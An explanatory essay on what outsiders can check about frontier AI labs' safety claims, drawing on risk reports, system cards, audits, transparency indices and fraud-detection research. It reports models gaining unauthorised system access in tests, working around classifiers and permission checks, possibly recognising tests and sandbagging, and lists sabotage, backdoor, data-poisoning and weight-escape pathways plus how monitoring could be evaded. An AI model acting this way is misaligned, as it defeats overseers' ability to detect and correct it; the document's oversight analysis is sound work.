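# What outside investigators can verify about frontier AI labs' safety claims

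## What frontier labs claim about safety and what it takes to check a claim

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Frontier labs publish a great deal about safety, including statements that they tested a model before release, that its safeguards work, that they monitor what it does inside the company, and that the risk of a catastrophe is low. A safety claim is any such statement about a model's behaviour or abilities, its safeguards, the lab's own conduct or the resulting risk. An outside investigator is anyone the lab does not employ who tries to check a safety claim. This can be a journalist, an academic, a regulator or an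 assessor, which is an organisation that the lab allows to access non-public models, records or staff.

Labs make most of their safety claims in documents that have become fairly standard. One is the safety framework, a lab's published policy on which tests and safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company to testing its models regularly against thresholds of catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. Anthropic can change these thresholds, and in August 2026 it reworded the ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

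A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests reported in the card.

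A risk report is a lab's written argument that the overall risk from its models, including unreleased ones, is at a stated level. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for future obligations. They rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic issued a broader report in February 2026 and a 186-page successor in August.

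### What a check can establish

A check on a safety claim can have three results. An outsider may confirm or refute the claim with evidence they gathered themselves, for instance by questioning a released model. The only support for the claim may be evidence the lab selected, and nobody else knows what the lab left out. Or the claim may be impossible to check at present, because the evidence is secret or because nobody has a method for measuring what the claim describes.

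When a company selects the evidence, expert review alone does not make that evidence independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with the company's August rating on behalf of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review gave readers a competent second opinion on Anthropic's evidence but no new evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review but did not use it.

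### Six kinds of claim

Claims about publication are the easiest to check, because an outsider only has to confirm that the document exists and appeared when the lab said it would. Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026, and the news site Axios covered it that day in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anyone can download the report, though the public copy has redactions.

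Outsiders can also test a released model's behaviour, up to a point. Anthropic stated in its September system card that Fable 5.1 lets users at every access level look for security flaws in source code. Anyone with an account can test that in an afternoon. But many of the card's results are for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. If an investigator who has only Fable 5.1 gets different results from Anthropic's, the safeguards may be the whole reason.

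It is easier to prove that a model has a dangerous capability than to rule it out, because one success is enough to prove it, while even a hundred failures may only mean that the tester prompted the model badly. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The decisive test would be to build the weapon, which nobody should do. Labs face the same difficulty with their own models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

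Conduct claims are about what the lab did, such as that it carried out a test or review, or gave a team the resources it had promised. The usual problem is that the lab's account may be incomplete. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

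Finding four known incidents a second time is some evidence that the search works, but four is a small number. An outsider would also want to see how Anthropic chose the pool of transcripts and, ideally, to plant a few fake incidents in it. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar had asked which period, models and types of test the first scan covered. It had also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, although there were in fact more.

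Claims about internal systems cover security, monitoring and internal deployment, which is a lab's use of a model within the company. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Outsiders cannot recount those completions or tell what the monitor missed. Lapses in these systems can also go unnoticed outside the lab for a long time. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for eleven months, ending in April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic. The news site learned of the gap from Anthropic's own risk report, and an outsider probably would not have found it otherwise.

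The remaining kind of claim concerns overall risk and future conduct. For example, Anthropic has said that it plans to assess the transcripts of a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders can check that statement by waiting to see whether the assessment appears. Waiting is much less useful for checking a rating of catastrophic risk, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the yearly chance is one in a thousand or one in twenty.

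### True statements and sound arguments

An investigator needs to check both whether a statement is true and whether it supports the conclusion drawn from it. Anthropic reported in the September card that its internal monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Even if an investigator read every alert and confirmed this, it would show that the model does not sandbag only if the monitoring would have caught it doing so. In the same card, Anthropic ranked Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Both statements can be true, but the second weakens the case that the model does not sandbag.

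Zvi Mowshowitz made this criticism of the August report in his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's case relies on the company noticing if its models were badly misaligned. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had not noticed at the time that 141,006 test runs had unintended internet access, and went back to look only after similar events at OpenAI. Anyone can make this kind of criticism without a lab's permission, using only the lab's text and a few public facts. It can show that a lab's argument does not support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

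### The August 2026 risk report, claim by claim

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the kinds of claim combine. It covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally and considers slightly more capable overall. The section addresses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways to this harm. A model might hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it outright, leave backdoors in code, poison the training data of later models, escape with its own weights, run hidden inside the company, undermine research at other AI developers, or undermine decisions in major governments.

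Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that misaligned computations would cause after all precautions. It sets aside harm through other pathways and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose, and splits the remainder by type of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it shows up across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it needs conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each type,

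risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that precautions fail to stop.

The formula is true by definition, so there is nothing in it to check. The substantive claims are the eight numbered ones, most of which are reasons to think one of the factors is small.

| Claim | Kind | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Dangerous capability | Own tests of hidden reasoning and concealed action on both models, in settings the models do not recognise as tests |
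| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Model behaviour | The full incident log with transcripts |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Model behaviour, argued partly from internal records | Training data and environments, raw test results, and the experiments in which Anthropic made models misaligned on purpose |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Model behaviour | Long access to both models and a way to search for rare triggers |
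| 5. Harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Internal systems | Records of what the monitoring covers, and drills with planted misbehaviour |
| 6. Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Internal systems | The same drills, on the assumption that earlier tests had missed the problem |
| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | Overall risk | Mainly argument: a credible ninth pathway would count against it |
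| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Internal systems and overall risk | Access controls on training data and code, and attempts to defeat them |

Because the public cannot use Model 2, claims about its behaviour are in effect claims about an internal system too. Nobody, including Anthropic, can yet measure everything the claims cover, because of how Anthropic defines misalignment. It counts a computation as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, and if it could influence the output. The computation need not be observable, and Anthropic grants that fully understanding it might take interpretability tools that do not yet exist.

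Claim 1 is the most important, and Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if it did. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company relies on. Several later claims are essentially that staff have looked for some form of misalignment and not seen it, which is reassuring only if the models cannot hide it. The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests in which models did poorly at reasoning without leaving a trace and at disguising their actions. A model that recognised those tests could have done poorly on purpose, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

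Independent evidence exists for one part of Claim 2. The UK AI Security Institute ran the tests in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, so Anthropic did not select that incident for public release. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report.

Claim 5 rests in part on a chain of four steps: a misaligned model would make many attempts at harm, many of the attempts would fall where monitoring operates, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the rest. The argument depends heavily on the second and third steps. In an invented example where monitoring catches each attempt with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one of thirty attempts is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. But if the model acts only where it has worked out that nobody is watching, the chance is close to zero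 however many attempts it makes. To learn which case is closer to the truth, an outsider would need the monitoring records and a drill, neither of which is public.

Claim 7 is the one that a reader can contest by reasoning alone. Mowshowitz did so, arguing that eight dangers a company has listed and prepared for are a poor sample of the dangers it has not thought of. But Mowshowitz found parts of the argument for Claim 3 hard to evaluate as an outsider, particularly those about Anthropic's training processes and its experiments with deliberately misaligned models.

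Anthropic concluded from these claims that the risk through the eight pathways was very low, but it raised its rating from "very low" in February to "low" because it had become less certain after the cybersecurity incidents. The change therefore reflects a loss of confidence more than a measured increase in risk. Mowshowitz added that the total risk could not have been rated below "low" anyway, since Anthropic rated one component of it "low" in Claim 8. The report contains no number that an outsider could compare with an observed rate.

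### Verifying claims or producing evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who takes part in METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this vagueness is widespread. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify, Cotra writes. Their public claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Methods are also unsettled. Labs report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

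On this view, the field first needs far more concrete evidence. Outside investigators should form hypotheses about risk and look for ways to test them, as scientists do, then publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy what works, and scientists with no stake in how fast a lab moves could join the debate over standards. The public could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a lab to get away with hiring friendly ones.

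In January, Brundage and colleagues argued for audits in which independent experts, with deep and secure access to non-public information, verify labs' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against regulations, industry best practice and the labs' own policies. Publication can't replace these audits, they argue, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Financial auditors already examine confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by the level of assurance provided, and concede that the two highest grades are not yet feasible.

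Cotra's objection is strong against claims like the eight above but much weaker against others. An auditor with the logs could determine whether a classifier ran on contractors' traffic in March 2026, or whether a search covered all the transcripts it should have, without a settled science of misalignment. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own metrics instead of validating the ones a company preselected, which is fairly close to the open-ended inquiry Cotra has in mind.

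The two proposals differ more over what the public should see. Brundage and colleagues would accept a summarised or redacted public report, with the full version going to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and would have an "auditor of auditors" to keep auditors honest. Cotra wants readers to be able to judge the evidence themselves, but admits that this has limits. For example, when METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

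## Who uncovered past corporate fraud, in numbers

Securities fraud at large American companies has produced enough lawsuits and news coverage for economists to count who exposes false corporate statements. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom, and tried to identify who first exposed each one.

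The economists started from 2,171 class actions, lawsuits in which shareholders who lost money sue together. Law firms file these almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a serious fraud at a large company was unlikely to be missing from the list. The bigger risk was counting baseless suits, so the economists kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped suits that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, along with a few special types. None of the 216 remaining cases reached a verdict, and the companies almost never admitted wrongdoing, so some may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

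Dyck and colleagues searched news archives to identify who first revealed each fraud, and found about 800 articles per case. A law student and at least one of the economists classified each case separately, and a year later the economists did it again without consulting the earlier answers. They credited whoever set the exposure in motion, even if the press called someone else the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider usually known as the whistleblower. They credited a newspaper only if its story did not attribute the information to anyone else, named or unnamed.

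Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, rarely identify themselves, so the economists inferred their role from trading data. They credited a short seller with exposing a fraud if bets against the company in the three months before the exposure were more than three standard deviations above the previous year's level. This raised the number of cases credited to short sellers from 5 to 22.

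In 64 of the 216 cases the company's own managers or board broke the news, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The other 152 divide as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud first | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share when larger fines and settlements count for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
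| Journalists and other media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to police company accounts, together exposed only 26 frauds, the same number as employees. The order of the top five is less certain than it looks in the table. Sampling error alone could put the employees' true share anywhere from about 11% to 23%, and the journalists' from 8% to 19%. Other figures circulate because Dyck and colleagues gave employees 19%, industry regulators 16% and the media 14% in an earlier working paper.

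The employees' share is probably too low, since some of the journalists and short sellers may have been secretly tipped off by insiders. It also measures only who exposed the frauds, not how often employees who know about a fraud speak up. The economists think that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If so, most of those employees kept quiet, because somebody else exposed the fraud first in 126 of the 152 cases.

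### Information and money

Dyck and colleagues also asked why some groups expose more fraud than others. They estimated that people without direct access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to be the one who exposed a given fraud. This gap faded when they gave more weight to the frauds with the largest penalties. They suggest that investigating takes substantial resources, so outsiders find it worthwhile only when the scandal is big. The journalists' results fit this explanation, since their share nearly doubles under the same weighting.

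The estimate is crude, however, because the economists counted employees and auditors as having inside access and the eight other groups as lacking it. Anything else that sets employees and auditors apart from the other groups is therefore included in the estimated effect of access.

The evidence on financial rewards is more direct. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This matters most in industries that bill the government heavily, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of the frauds elsewhere. Three whistleblower suits in the sample had already paid out $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The proportion of frivolous suits was lower in healthcare than in other industries, which suggests that the rewards did not encourage false accusations. The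 percentages imply that employees exposed only about seven of the seventeen healthcare frauds, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Without such a reward, speaking up usually did serious harm to employees' careers. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. By contrast, none of the 17 journalists whose careers the economists followed had moved to a lesser job a year later, compared with 12% of similar colleagues.

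Auditors had reason to stay quiet too. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors across all the frauds that outsiders exposed. But auditors' share of exposures rose from 6% to 24% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which moved the hiring of auditors from managers to independent directors. Auditors also faced greater legal risk by then, and the study cannot separate the two causes. Both changed auditors' incentives, so the rise is relevant to assessors that work at an AI lab's invitation.

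### The frauds nobody found

All these shares describe frauds that were detected. As Zingales told Fortune (2023), "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught". *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as a natural experiment.

Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of them had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for anything Andersen might have missed. Journalists, short sellers and investment firms also examined these companies more closely. The economists counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. Companies could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny when those frauds began, so it could not have deterred the frauds.

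If a share *f* of companies commit fraud and normal scrutiny catches a share *d* of those frauds, the rate of exposed fraud among companies with other auditors is *f* × *d*. If Andersen's former clients committed fraud at the same rate and the extra scrutiny caught all of it, their rate of exposed fraud is *f*. Dividing the first rate by the second gives *d*, the detection rate.

The clearest figures are for restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. The 2,757 companies in the study had 168 restatements, excluding clerical errors. The published estimates imply that 51 of these were at the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 were at the other 2,404 companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 0.34. The same method gave 0.29 for frauds that auditors helped expose, 0.47 for securities class actions in general and 0.52 for cases in which the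 SEC took action.

The economists' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It pools the restatements and the auditor-exposed frauds, because new auditors were best placed to find those. At that rate, the number of hidden frauds for each one found is

(1 − 0.33) ÷ 0.33 ≈ 2.

The interval runs from 1.2 to about 3. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out. Dividing by 0.33, the share of frauds that come out, suggests that about 10% were committing one in total. A clean record is therefore fairly weak reassurance. If a company has a 10% chance of committing fraud, hearing nothing lowers that chance only to about 7%.

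The calculation works only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies to begin with. Despite Andersen's reputation, Dyck and colleagues found no significant sign that its clients were worse on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. The gap also disappeared between 2004 and 2006, once the extra scrutiny had faded.

The assumption that the scrutiny caught every fraud is less plausible, but if it is wrong, the true detection rate is lower than estimated. If the scrutiny caught only 80% of frauds at former Andersen clients, normal detection would be about 0.27, with nearly three hidden frauds for each one found. The true rate would be higher than estimated if nervous new auditors demanded restatements of defensible accounts. This objection applies less to the estimate for auditor-exposed frauds, but that estimate rests on only 21 cases.

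### What happens when a newspaper closes

Journalists may also prevent misconduct, which a count of exposures cannot show. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) looked for this effect by studying 33 closures of local daily papers in the United States between 2003 and 2015. The closures affected 1,357 factories, shops and other sites of listed companies. For each site, they compared federal violations and penalties in the three years before the closure with the three years after, then subtracted the change over the same period at sites in places that had kept their papers.

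After a newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The average closure affected about 41 sites, where the extra penalties totalled roughly $1.2 million over three years. Heese and colleagues could count only violations that an agency detected and penalised. If losing a newspaper also makes violations harder to detect, the real increase in misconduct was larger.

Two results count against the possibility that local economic decline caused both the newspaper closures and the increase in violations. The increase was concentrated in counties that had only one paper, and among large or heavily covered companies. It also appeared when the researchers looked only at closures they could attribute to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers and had no obvious effect on workplace safety or pollution.

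The two research teams appear to disagree about who first revealed the well-known fraud at the telephone company Qwest. Heese and colleagues say the *Rocky Mountain News*, a Denver paper that closed in 2009, broke the story, while Dyck and colleagues credit the *Wall Street Journal*. They may mean different parts of the affair, but the difference shows how much judgement goes into deciding who revealed a fraud first.

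### How far the figures carry over to AI labs

Some of the conditions that helped expose these frauds also exist at frontier labs. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company with audited accounts. Any lab with publicly traded shares attracts financial analysts and short sellers, who exposed 43 of the 152 frauds. But they look for news that will move a share price, and a case entered the sample only if shareholders sued. A lab could spend years overstating how well its monitoring works without costing shareholders anything. Its financial auditors would be unlikely to notice, because they check its accounts, not its safety classifiers.

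The definition of fraud applies less well to AI labs' safety claims. Dyck and colleagues explain that, in legal practice, fraud requires a material and intentional misrepresentation. Some claims about technology fit this definition easily. Roughly 40% of the 216 cases involved no correction to the accounts, including one about a product. Ascend Communications allegedly promised to ship a fast modem before a competitor did, despite strong indications that it could not. The *San Francisco Chronicle* exposed the case. A lab that knowingly reported a safety test it had never run could be in a similar position.

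But a lab can also overstate safety without deceit, by trusting a flawed test or reading an ambiguous result too favourably. For example, Anthropic's first count of its cybersecurity incidents was too low because its scan had missed some transcripts.

At least one person behind a fraud knows the truth, but a lab may overstate a model's safety without anyone there realizing it. The fraud studies are a reasonable guide to who might speak up about facts employees can know, such as whether a classifier was running or whether a promised test took place. They don't help with a hidden flaw that nobody at the lab has noticed, because no employee could report it.

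Labs have many employees and contractors who could expose wrongdoing, but fewer regulators who could. Industry regulators exposed as many past frauds as journalists did, sometimes while using their powers for another purpose. Few agencies have such routine access to AI labs. The UK AI Security Institute, whose own tests caught Mythos 5 misbehaving, comes close but is not a regulator. Labs already get plenty of press attention, and the newspaper effect was concentrated in places with a single paper, so one more reporter covering a famous lab might deter little unless that reporter has information the others lack.

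The detection rate for corporate fraud can't be used as an estimate for frontier AI labs. The Andersen calculation needed 2,757 companies, and there are only a handful of frontier labs, so multiplying the known problems at labs by three would be a mistake. The closest comparison so far is Anthropic's search of its own transcripts, in which the first scan found three of the four serious incidents that a much larger search later found. If the larger search missed nothing, the first scan had a detection rate of three-quarters. As with Andersen's clients, this is the most favourable estimate, and it is based on only four incidents and two searches that Anthropic ran itself.

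## Comparing company publications with promises and with fuller records

An outside investigator without access to a lab can still check whether its publications, such as system cards, contradict its promises, its earlier publications, or a fuller record held by someone else, such as a regulator. Fuller records are the most useful because they can reveal what a company left out. The best-known example of this kind of comparison comes from drug research.

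### Two accounts of the same drug trials

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and co-authors compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published about them. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved, but the journals carried only some of the trials.

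The team went through the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants and listed every trial that randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. There were 74, with 12,564 patients. The team then searched literature databases and contacted the companies behind the trials to find the matching articles, as *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* explains. The counts in *Reporting bias in medical research* work out as follows:

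| The FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who relied on the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive. The FDA counted only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) as positive. The drugs' overall effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

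Unpublished trials account for only about half of the gap. If every published article had matched the FDA's verdict, 37 of the 51 (73%) would have been positive. The rest of the gap comes from the 11 articles that presented a negative or questionable trial as a success.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* describes how this happened in a later set of 105 trials, which included the original 74. A trial's plan names a primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the drug worked. Some articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one. A reader of such an article would have no reason to doubt that the trial had succeeded. Only the FDA's reviews showed that the trial was not positive when analysed according to its plan.

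The method needed a complete second record. Without the FDA's list, Turner's team could have read every journal and still not known that 23 trials were missing. Even the public version of the FDA's record was incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used freedom of information law to get the agency's files on six antidepressants, but the files lacked the average results of nine trials in which the drug had not significantly beaten the placebo. The researchers found four of those nine results on a drug company's website. The files also left out any trial that a company ran after approval.

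AI labs do not have to register their safety tests in advance. If a system card reports ten reassuring tests, a reader cannot tell whether the lab ran ten or thirty, or whether it chose the measure of success after seeing the results. Most outside comparisons of AI companies therefore check what the companies publish against a checklist rather than a separate record of the tests.

### What the scorecards measure

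*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Foundation models are large general-purpose models used to build other products. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public material. Two scorers answered each question separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

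The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the team kept only nine questions unchanged and made several others stricter. But seven of the nine companies that were scored in both years did worse, including OpenAI, which fell from 49 to 35, and Meta, which fell from 60 to 31.

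The index also shows that comparing a company's publications over time can reveal what it has stopped disclosing. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gave the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it a year later. Outsiders can confirm these changes without inside information because both versions are public.

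The index found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results may invite lawsuits.

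That resembles the incentive behind the antidepressant literature, but the evidence is weaker. The FDA's files showed that the missing trials existed. No comparable files show whether the other nine AI companies ran risk tests and withheld the results or never ran them.

A high score on this index means that a company discloses a lot, not that the disclosures are true or that the model is safe. For example, a company can earn a point for publishing thresholds at which it would consider a risk unacceptable, even if it then ignores them.

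The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge conduct as well. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven AI and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence came from public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

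| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

The existential safety column covers how companies are preparing for AI that might escape human control. According to the index's summary, no company scores above a C- in this column, although the best grade in its table is a D+.

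These grades are expert opinions, and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The difference between Anthropic's C+ and Mistral's F is probably too large to depend on who was on the panel, but the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI might depend on it. The companies with the best grades also tend to publish the most, partly because sharing information is one of the six areas. The scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

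### Withdrawn pledges and missing documents

The AI Safety Index's most solid finding comes from comparing companies with their past promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. The Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or dropped the pledge, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts".

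Anyone who has both versions of a framework can check such a finding. It shows that the promise changed, not that the company broke it, because labs generally reserve the right to revise their frameworks. Mowshowitz takes these documents seriously but no longer literally, and would expect a lab to change a threshold or find another way around it if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes loosen, but wants a much higher bar for loosening them when a model is about to cross a threshold.

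For some promises, companies publish almost nothing that investigators can check. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang and colleagues checked the public evidence for each commitment and found the least for this one. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about it. This does not prove that they broke the commitment, since a company can protect its weights well without publishing anything. When Wan and colleagues asked about weight security a year later, 8 of their 13 companies disclosed their measures, some for the first time, so at least part of the earlier silence was a choice not to publish. However, these disclosures do not prove that the measures work.

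Companies also report on themselves. Anthropic, for example, keeps a public page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. The page is a convenient list of promises to check, but it is not independent evidence that the company has kept them.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* tracks what 13 developers publish about the effects of their models after release, such as how people use them and which incidents occur. It warns that companies increasingly disclose information privately under voluntary commitments and recent laws. If that continues, there may eventually be files on AI like the FDA's, but outsiders will need access to use them.

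A missing document is much easier to spot. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report, although its report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of harmful request that the model should handle with care. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, Google's version of a system card, until April. A late card means the public is using a model before outsiders can read how the company tested it, but it does not show that the company skipped the tests.

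Looking for missing system cards also works only for models that the public knows about. A lab has no deadline for publishing a system card if the model stays inside the company. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), but the public learned that it existed only when Anthropic chose to describe it.

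### When a broken promise may break the law

A California law, SB 53, has turned some of these comparisons into legal questions for large developers. Since January 2026, it has required them to publish a safety framework that explains how they will prevent catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, so a missing document can now be a violation. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

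If an outsider finds a contradiction, only California's attorney general can sue under these rules, and the penalties may run into millions of dollars. The state also receives reports of some serious incidents, but they go to an emergency office and not to the public, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made what may be the first public accusation under the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging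 safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model has both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and had tried to clarify it in the system card released with the model.

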